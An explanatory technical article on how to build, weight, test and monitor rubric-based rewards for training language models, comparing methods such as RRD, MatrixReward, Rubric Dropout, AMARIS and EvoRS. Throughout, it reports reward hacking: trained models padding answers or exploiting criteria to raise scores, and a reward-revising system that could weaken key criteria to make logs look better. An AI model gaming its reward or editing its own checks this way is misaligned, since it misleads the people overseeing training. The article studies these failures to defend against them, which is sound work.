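1. Collect eight sample answers to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and have a language model write a first rubric with these answers in view.
2. Find every criterion that more than two of the eight answers meet. Treat it as too broad and ask the model to break it into finer criteria.
3. Discard any criterion that prefers the output of a weak model (Llama3-8B) to that of a stronger one (GPT-4o), since it probably points the wrong way.
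4. Have a language model remove criteria that substantially overlap with others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the filters have rejected 15 proposals, then set the weights.

On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, rubrics grew from an average of 7.4 criteria to about 20, mostly within three rounds. Step 2 tends to create overlap that step 4 has to remove, because the published algorithm adds the finer criteria to the list but keeps the broad one that contains them. The filter in step 3 can discard good criteria. The researchers warn that it may fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and recommend turning it off in those domains.

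### What whitening does to a duplicate

If we knew every edge, the weights that minimize the bound would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\boldsymbol{\mu}$. Estimating the edges requires labelled preferences, which are usually unavailable. If we assume they are all equal, we get inverse-covariance weights, $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. RRD instead uses

$$\mathbf{w} \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}.$$

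Whitening converts the criteria into uncorrelated combinations with equal variance, weights them equally, and converts the result back into weights for the original criteria.

We can test both rules on the two copies and the independent criterion from before. If all three have a variance of 1 and the first two have a correlation of $r$, whitening gives each of those two a weight of $1/\sqrt{1+r}$, compared with 1 for the independent criterion. Inverse-covariance weights give them $1/(1+r)$. (An exact copy makes the matrix impossible to invert, so the table uses the limit as $r$ approaches 1.)

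| Weights | Each copy | Independent criterion | Copies' share of weight | Copies' share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 67% | 80% |
| Whitened | 0.71 | 1 | 59% | 67% |
| Inverse-covariance | 0.50 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Whitening therefore removes only part of the double counting. With $n$ copies, the duplicated property gets a total weight of $\sqrt{n}$, so a developer who writes the same criterion four times still gives it double weight. Deleting the extra copies, or dividing one criterion's weight among them, removes the double counting completely.

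There is a reason to stop halfway. Inverse-covariance weights can become negative, which would make training discourage something the rubric asks for. Suppose two independent criteria are each met half the time, and a third holds exactly when both of them do. With all variances scaled to 1, inverse-covariance weighting gives the third criterion −0.46 and the others 1.27 each. Whitening gives 0.41 and 0.98. (Whitened weights can also turn negative, but this takes stronger correlations.)

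The proof that whitened weights are best assumes we know nothing about the edges after whitening, except that none is negative and none is expected to be larger than another. For the duplicate pair, whitened weights minimize the bound only if each copy has an edge about 1.41 times as large as the independent criterion's. So the method implicitly treats criteria that agree with others as more informative, which may not be true.

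Choosing which covariance to use is a more serious problem. In the error bound, $\Sigma$ describes the noise that remains once we know which answer is better. Without labels, a developer can only measure the covariance of the scores themselves, which also includes agreement between criteria that are both right. Suppose two criteria pick the better answer 90% of the time, a third does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Whitening based on the noise gives the two good criteria 38% of the weight each and the poor one 23%. Whitening based on the scores gives the good criteria only 31% each and the poor one 38%, because it reduces the weight of criteria that agree, even when they agree because they are usually right.

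### How well RRD works

Shen, Qiu and colleagues tested the rubrics on two sets of answer pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in the version they used, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,200 pairs that people had compared. The same model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1-405B, wrote the rubric and judged the answers. The table shows how often the model picked the better answer.

| Method | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama | PPE, Llama |
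|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Rubric written with sample answers in view | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| RRD, weights from a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from better criteria. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, RRD with equal weights scores 14.4 points higher than using no rubric, and whitening adds another 3.3. Whitened weights lead model-assigned ones by 0.9 points on JudgeBench, or about three pairs, which could easily be chance. Their leads of 1.1 and 1.2 points on PPE are more convincing because PPE is much larger. In Yang and colleagues' tests, pairwise importance judgments did slightly better than correlation-based weights.

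The best evidence that whitening counteracts overlap comes from varying the stopping point. When RRD stopped after 20 rejected proposals instead of 15, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights, but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights. The extra criteria apparently added overlap that whitening could correct for. The choice of sample answers mattered much more than the stopping point or the weighting. Using samples from GPT-4o alone lowered accuracy with whitened weights to 62.3%.

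The researchers then trained two models on 4,000 everyday prompts, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. These are the scores on BiGGen Bench, a broad test of open-ended tasks:

| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 67.0 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 |
| RRD, weights from a language model | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 |

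Whitening again did best, beating equal weights by 1.5 and 2.5 points, but the table has no error bars. Weights generated by a language model did slightly worse than equal weights, although they had improved accuracy on answer pairs.

The paper also reports that RRD raised the training reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics. These percentages are hard to compare because each method's gain is measured with its own reward. RRD keeps splitting criteria that many answers meet, so its rewards probably start lower and have more room to rise.

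### MatrixReward

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, recompute the weights for every rollout group. Their method works with three to five criteria per prompt:

1. For each criterion, the judge compares every pair of the eight answers. An answer's score on the criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins, counting a tie as half a win.
2. Code rescales the scores on each criterion so that the worst answer gets 0 and the best gets 1, and computes their standard deviation $\sigma_k$. If all the answers tie, the criterion gets zero in this step and the next.
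3. Each criterion gets a weight based on its spread and on its correlations $\rho_{k\ell}$ with the other criteria:

$$a_k \propto \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell}).$$

4. Code mixes these weights with the importance weights from the original rubric, in proportions that depend on the group.

The reward then depends on how close an answer's weighted scores are to the best scores in the group and how far they are from the worst.

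With two copies and one independent criterion, the sum in step 3 gives each copy a factor of 1 and the independent criterion a factor of 2. If the spreads are equal, the two copies together get half of the weight. But this correction weakens in longer rubrics, because the sum covers all the other criteria and a single duplicate hardly changes it. The table shows how much of the weight goes to the duplicated property when the other criteria are all independent and have equal spreads.

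| Weights | Beside 1 other criterion | Beside 9 other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67% | 18% |
| Whitened | 59% | 14% |
| MatrixReward, before mixing | 50% | 17% |
| Inverse-covariance | 50% | 10% |

The formula also ignores how important each criterion is. We can apply it to the chest-pain verdicts if we reword C6 as avoiding the unsafe dose. C1 and C6 then get 24% of the weight each, C2 and C3 get 18% each, C4 gets 16% and tone gets 0%. In a plain sum with these weights, Q and R would tie for first place at 0.76, ahead of S at 0.63 and P at 0.47. Correlations between criteria don't show that sending the user to hospital matters most, so the method adds the original weights back in.

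Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of the reward and averaged the results over four benchmarks. The full method scored 63.02, compared with 60.24 when only the original importance weights were used. Weights based on the spread of the scores but not their correlations scored 61.46. Accounting for correlations may therefore add about 1.5 points, although the version without them also measured spread differently. The averages have no error bars, and the same model judged the answers in training and in the final tests.

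The average fell to 61.05 when the researchers adjusted the distances for the full covariance between criteria, which is further evidence against whitening. They note that such an adjustment gives less weight to quality that the criteria share and more to what is peculiar to each criterion.

### Shared quality or repeated wording

An example in the same paper shows how strongly distinct criteria can correlate. The user asked for a poem about a girl who doesn't give him butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings won't. The four criteria were originality, the requested contrast, poetic craft and a sincere romantic tone. Few readers would call these paraphrases of each other, but the published figures imply an average correlation of about 0.76 across the eight answers. If we treated all of that correlation as shared error, the four criteria would be equivalent to only 1.2 independent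 ones.

Better poems may be better in every respect. The judge's overall impression may also have influenced each verdict. All eight answers were poems, yet their win rates on the criterion of being an original poem ranged from 29% to 89%. Some may have lost because they included an explanation, which also counted against them under that criterion, but general quality probably affected these comparisons too.

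Yazdani and colleagues checked their model's assumption of independent verdicts with a test that helps separate shared quality from repeated wording. If the assumption holds, two criteria should stop predicting each other when we compare only answers of the same quality. If they still do, the same evidence probably counts twice. The test has three parts:

1. Measure how much the verdict on one criterion helps predict the verdict on another (their mutual information).
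2. Calculate how much of this the estimated quality of the answers explains.
3. Compare what is left over with the amount that chance would produce if the verdicts were truly independent at each level of quality.

Estimated quality explained between 72.8% and 85.3% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Among the pairs with the most similar wording, the share that still overlapped after accounting for quality was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points higher than chance. Among the pairs with the least similar wording, it was within 0.7 points of chance. So most of the correlation in these rubrics seems to reflect shared quality, and most of the double counting seems to occur between criteria with similar wording.

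This supports checking for similar wording first and correlation second. If two criteria still depend on each other after accounting for estimated quality, that alone doesn't prove they are redundant, because one may be a prerequisite for the other. For example, code that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, however good it is otherwise. Checking for this remaining dependence can also miss a large group of duplicates. If most of a rubric repeats one property, the estimated quality will largely measure that property and will seem to explain why the duplicates agree.

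### Estimating correlations from a few answers

Any rule that uses correlations first has to estimate them, usually from a single rollout group. With eight answers, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.8, even for graded scores that follow a normal distribution. Estimates from yes/no verdicts can be even less reliable. If two unrelated criteria are each met by exactly one of the eight answers, there is a one-in-eight chance that it's the same answer, which gives a perfect correlation.

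Many criteria provide no estimate of correlation. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria got the same verdict on every answer in a group, and correlation is undefined for a criterion that doesn't vary. They also measured pass rates on two separate sets of eight answers. For criteria that answers met between 10% and 90% of the time, the pass rates from the two sets had a correlation of only about 0.71, even though a pass rate is much easier to estimate than a correlation between two criteria.

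Whitening also requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible with eight answers and 20 criteria. Eight answers can vary in at most seven independent directions, so the matrix has at least 13 directions with no variance. Shen, Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes reliable as the number of scored answers grows, but their proof requires some variance in every direction. A developer would need to score more answers or shrink the estimated correlations toward zero before computing the weights.

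More answers from the same model wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the correlations depend on which model wrote them. Shen, Qiu and colleagues describe the covariance as "an intrinsic property of the rubric set", which seems too strong. If we add four answers from a weaker model to the chest-pain group, and none of them meets C1 or C2, the correlation between those two criteria rises from −0.58 to +0.15, although the rubric hasn't changed. A model's answers also change during training, so weights computed at the start may soon correct for an overlap that no longer exists.

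### When repetition means importance

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping overlapping criteria in *Many Voices, One Reward*. They have a language model write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They then pool the lists and delete a criterion only if its text exactly matches an earlier one. If several roles independently produce similar criteria, they argue, this agreement can show that the requirement is important, and merging the criteria would reduce its influence. A language model that decides what to merge may also introduce its own biases.

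They tested this by having a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones. The table shows accuracy in picking the better answer.

| Model that writes and applies the rubric | RewardBench 2, pooled | RewardBench 2, merged | JudgeBench, pooled | JudgeBench, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.2 | 46.2 | 55.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.3 | 59.2 | 65.1 | 57.1 |

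Merging lowered accuracy by 5 to 13 points, but the experiment doesn't show that repetition was useful. The same step also removed conflicting criteria, some of which may have been valuable. A shorter rubric also has fewer possible totals, so it produces more ties, which RewardBench 2 counts as errors. A fairer test would merge only the duplicates and give each merged criterion the total weight of its parts.

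Agreement between the roles is also weaker evidence than it looks, since one model plays all five. If their opinions correlate at 0.6, the five together count as about 1.5 independent opinions. Still, using different roles seems to help. When Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B write a rubric five times without assigning roles and pooled the results, accuracy on JudgeBench was 45.1%, ten points below the version with roles. The gain may come from covering more topics, emphasizing the important ones, or both.

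A developer can emphasize a criterion without duplicating it. If four of the five roles ask for a clear instruction to go to hospital, the rubric can include that criterion once, with a higher weight. The developer can then see that weight, compare it with the penalty for an unsafe dose, and change it if it seems wrong. Paraphrases can still be useful, because averaging the judge's verdicts on two wordings may cancel some of its errors. The two wordings should then share one criterion's weight.

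## Testing a rule before and during training

Every aggregation rule so far has ranked some of the chest-pain answers well and others badly, and the formula alone doesn't show how a rule will treat real answers. A developer can find out cheaply before training. The first step is to sample eight answers to each of a few hundred prompts, using the model in its state before training, and have the judge score every criterion once. Code can then apply any explicit rule to the same stored verdicts. (Implicit aggregation requires new judge calls.)

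The criteria and the judge have to stay the same throughout a comparison of rules, because switching judges could easily hide the effect of a new rule. When Rao and Callison-Burch scored the same research reports with two judges, the average for OpenAI's system was 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash.

### Four tests before training

| Test | Number to record | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
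| Human preference pairs | Share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, counting ties as half | The rule does worse than the weighted mean, or no better than always picking the longer answer |
| Hand-written answers in a known order | Pairs in the wrong order, and ties | A dangerous or useless answer ties with or beats a sound one |
| One criterion duplicated | Share of answer pairs whose order changes | More than 5% change, or any hand-written pair reverses |
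| Essential content deleted | Average fall in reward, compared with the effect of a paraphrase | The fall is no larger than the paraphrase's effect |

These limits are rules of thumb, not experimental results.

For the first test, suppose doctors prefer S to the other three chest-pain answers, and P to Q and R, but can't agree on whether Q or R is better. That gives five pairs with an agreed order. The weighted mean ranks two correctly and two incorrectly, and ties one, so it scores 50%, no better than guessing. Equal weights score 20%, and the rule with two vetoes scores 100%.

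It also helps to record the share of ties. If a tie counts as half right, a rule that ties on 60% of pairs and gets the rest right scores 70%, the same as a rule that never ties and is right 70% of the time, but the two would train a model quite differently. Only the pairs on which two rules disagree matter for comparing them. If they disagree on 60 of 400 pairs and the new rule is right on 38 of those, it scores four points higher. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 20.

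The hand-written answers should include some that are plain but sound, like P, and some that are elaborate but seriously flawed, like R. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with existing answers to writing prompts, grouping them into types of 20 answers each and scoring them in several ways. The 20 answers that invented facts or authorities averaged 0.96 on a checklist, 0.71 on graded scores and 0.42 under a method that deducts points for faults. The checklist therefore left honest answers almost no room to score higher.

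The duplication test adds an exact copy of one criterion, with the same weight and verdicts. If we copy C2 (naming causes) in the chest-pain rubric, Q rises from 7 points to 9 and R from 8 to 10, while S stays at 8. Q, which leaves the patient at home, now beats S. With vetoes on C1 and C6, the same copy changes no rankings. The best criteria to copy first are those that account for a large share of the reward's variance.

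The deletion test needs new verdicts because it changes the text. If S loses its advice to go to hospital, its weighted mean falls from 0.67 to 0.25, a drop of six times the standard deviation of its group. The weighted mean therefore passes this test easily, although it failed the preference test. The deletion test shows whether the essential content raises the reward, and the hand-written answers show whether other content can make up for its absence. In the clinical editing experiment described earlier, the weighted mean failed even the deletion test.

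If deleting content from a response barely lowers the reward, the judge's verdict on that content shows where the fault is. If the judge still gives credit for the content, the judge needs fixing. Otherwise, the fault is in the rule for combining scores.

### Writing the rule in code

The hand-written answers can also catch programming mistakes. Hugging Face's *Rubrics* is a tutorial for OpenEnv, an open framework for building training environments. It describes components that a developer can nest inside each other:

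- `WeightedSum` combines the scores of its parts, with weights that must add up to 1.
- `Gate` returns 0 if the score inside it is below a threshold, and otherwise returns that score unchanged.
- `Sequential` runs its parts in order and returns 0 as soon as one of them scores 0.

A gate works as a veto only if it is outside the weighted sum. One example in the tutorial puts a compilation gate inside the sum, with a weight of 0.2, so code that doesn't compile loses that 0.2 but can still earn points for style. Suppose we reword C6 as avoiding the unsafe dose and divide all the chest-pain weights by 16 so that they add up to 1. R still gets 0.75 and ties with S if the gate on C6 is inside the weighted sum, but gets 0 if we use `Sequential` and put the gate before the sum.

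OpenEnv keeps the latest score of every component, and `named_rubrics()` lists them for logging. But `Sequential` skips everything after a failure, so pass rates for later criteria cover only the answers that passed the earlier ones and will probably be too high.

Autorubric, Rao and Callison-Burch's open framework, has each judge assess each criterion separately and combines the votes by majority, weighted majority, unanimity or a single vote. Requiring unanimity is one way to get the second judgment suggested earlier for vetoes.

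It scores each answer by the weighted mean, clipped to between 0 and 1, which has the drawbacks in training discussed earlier. If a rubric contains only penalties, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault, which avoids the reversed ranking that Lan's printed formula would give.

A judge can also reply that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer chooses whether to skip the criterion or give it zero, partial credit or a fail. The paper's benchmark runs skip it by default. In training, skipping could reward answers for avoiding a topic, as in the earlier example with C3.

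### Reading the training log

A rule that tests well before training can still fail during training, because the model's answers change. A developer should log the readings in the table below every 20 to 50 steps. The table uses invented numbers for three runs on chest-pain prompts, all scored by the weighted mean with a veto on unsafe doses. Each cell gives the value at the start and after 200 steps.

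| Reading (invented) | Compensation | Saturation | Faulty veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.52 → 0.69 | 0.52 → 0.98 | 0.41 → 0.61 |
| Pass rate, C1: emergency care | 60% → 48% | 60% → 99% | 60% → 63% |
| Pass rate, C4: warning signs | 45% → 93% | 45% → 98% | 45% → 60% |
| Groups with no reward difference | 8% → 6% | 8% → 67% | 10% → 9% |
| Answers the veto rejects | 6% → 7% | 6% → 1% | 25% → 5% |
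| Rejections a human upholds | 18/20 → 17/20 | 18/20 → 9/10 | 6/20 → 4/20 |
| Average length (characters) | 1,500 → 4,800 | 1,500 → 1,900 | 1,500 → 1,100 |
| Score on criteria kept out of training | 50 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 50 → 43 |

The average reward rises in all three runs, so it can't tell them apart.

In the first run, the model has learned to list warning signs but tells fewer people to go to hospital. Its answers have tripled in length, and its score on unseen criteria has dropped. The developer should stop the run, go back to the last checkpoint before that score began to fall, and change the rule. A fall in the pass rate of any essential criterion is enough reason to stop.

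The second run has gone well, but the model now learns nothing from two thirds of the groups because their answers all get the same reward. Once more than half of the groups have no reward difference, the run should get harder criteria or end. The average score can look unremarkable when this happens. Li and colleagues compared answers from before and after 120 steps of training with fixed rubrics. The average checklist score had risen from 0.88 to 0.95, but the share of groups with no reward difference had risen from 18.8% to 53.1%. With graded scores for the same answers, that share fell from 50.0% to 34.4%.

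In the third run, people upheld only 6 of the first 20 rejections they checked, so the veto's falling rejection rate doesn't show that training is working. Perhaps the judge treats any mention of medicine as an unsafe dose. If so, the model has learned to stop mentioning medicine, including the patient's own prescriptions, which would explain why its answers are shorter and score worse on the unseen criteria. Twenty checks are enough to show that this veto is unreliable, since 6 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 54%. Confirming that a veto is reliable takes more checks, because even 18 out of 20 is compatible with anything from 68% to 99%. A reasonable policy is to switch off a veto when people uphold fewer than 80% of its rejections, and to check some accepted answers for faults it missed.

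### A second judge and random criteria

*Rubric Dropout* gives an example of such a log from a real run. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the model on prompts and criteria it had not trained on. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both scored the answers.

During ordinary rubric training on medical prompts, the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600, and every answer late in training hit the length limit. A judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount couldn't make the two scores move in opposite directions, but a judge whose errors change with the model's style could.

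The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. A trick that satisfies one criterion should then earn reward only some of the time. All the answers in a rollout group are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. This table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, 8B | Medicine, 4B | Medicine, 1.7B | Science, 8B | Science, 4B | Science, 1.7B |
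|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 23.2 | 16.3 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 34.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 23.9 | 18.0 | 56.8 | 47.0 | 36.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 26.2 | 16.3 | 57.4 | 43.7 | 37.8 |

The gains in science look substantial, but those in medicine may be mostly noise, since nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated only one setting, the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, and the second score was no better than that of ordinary training.

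The same problem affects Block Dropout, a version that drops similarly worded criteria together so that a model can't keep earning reward for the same trick through a near-copy. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point lead was calculated using the weaker of the two repeated runs, and averaging both runs of each method reduces it to under one point. The paper also found that POW3R did 1.2 points worse than fixed weights in medicine, but the version tested lacked the category balancing and the gradual updates.

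Dropout slowed the decline but raised the peak only slightly. The 8B science model peaked at 67.5% with ordinary training and 69.8% with half the criteria dropped, before both got worse. A developer therefore gains far more by logging the second judge's score and keeping the best checkpoint than by using dropout alone.

Dropping criteria at random is also risky when one of them is essential. On a step that leaves out C1, the chest-pain answers score 1, 7, 3 and 3 points, so Q gets an advantage of 1.61 and the other three get negative advantages. Exempting essential criteria and vetoes from being dropped would avoid this. The paper mentions exemptions as a possible extension but doesn't test them.

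### Revising the reward during training

Two other systems use a language model to read the log and repair the reward. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises only the rubric. At each step, one model checks every answer for signs of gaming and flaws in the criteria, and another summarizes the batch. The system stores these analyses and summaries, along with each revision and the reasons for it. Before the next revision, it retrieves the last four summaries and the results of about ten searches of older records. It can then add, delete, reword, reweight, merge or split criteria.

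EvoRS can also change how the reward scores each criterion and combines the results, for example by adding a separate deduction for a fault. Every five steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their scores, identifies a problem and proposes several new versions of the reward. Code then applies the old version and each new one to the same recent answers, much like the tests before training. A new version must meet these conditions, among others:

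- It runs without errors on every answer.
- None of its measured properties, such as stability or resistance to gaming, gets worse by 0.05 or more.
- Its scores have a standard deviation of at least 0.02 and a range of at least 0.05, not counting variation that comes only from penalties.

The system adopts the version that best fixes the problem while leaving good answers' scores intact. If none is better than the current reward, it keeps the current one.

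AMARIS and EvoRS both tested whether the reward has to change during training or whether the final version would have worked from the start. AMARIS trained Qwen2.5-7B for up to 400 steps, and EvoRS trained Qwen3-4B for 120. "Limited revision" means revising without stored records in AMARIS, and changing only the criteria in EvoRS.

| Reward | AMARIS, GPQA-Diamond | AMARIS, HealthBench | EvoRS, WritingBench | EvoRS, role-play |
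|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version, fixed | 38.9 | 33.7 | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Limited revision | 39.1 | 33.9 | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final version, fixed from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Revised throughout | 41.2 | 35.5 | 57.0 | 65.7 |

With AMARIS, the final rubric recovered nearly all the gain when the researchers used it from the start, so a developer could improve a rubric in one run and keep it fixed in later ones. With EvoRS, the final reward recovered very little, possibly because it had specialized in catching tricks that the model learns late in training, which would be little help early on. But the error estimates in both papers come from repeating or resampling the tests, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

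The role-play result is the strongest of these. The EvoRS model scored higher than a model trained on fixed rubrics written for each prompt in 145 of 194 conversations. It also repeated 1.1% of its sentences, compared with 15.8% for the fixed-rubric model, and that count doesn't depend on a judge. The writing result was close to even, with 502 wins and 463 losses for EvoRS.

The systems also require more computation and time. AMARIS uses about 2.7 million tokens per step to analyze and revise its rubrics. Doing this alongside training lengthens a run by about 5%, while pausing training for each revision lengthens it by 92%. An average EvoRS step took 802 seconds, compared with 664 for the fixed rubrics.

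A system that can rewrite the reward could also weaken the criteria that matter most. It seems safer to prevent it from changing vetoes and to hide the held-out criteria from it. Otherwise, it may learn to make the log look better without improving the answers. EvoRS hid its audit categories from the model that revised the reward, which makes the drop in gaming that the audit found more believable. After EvoRS training, 6.5% of writing answers contained a known trick, compared with 7.7% before training and 14.7% after training on the fixed rubrics.
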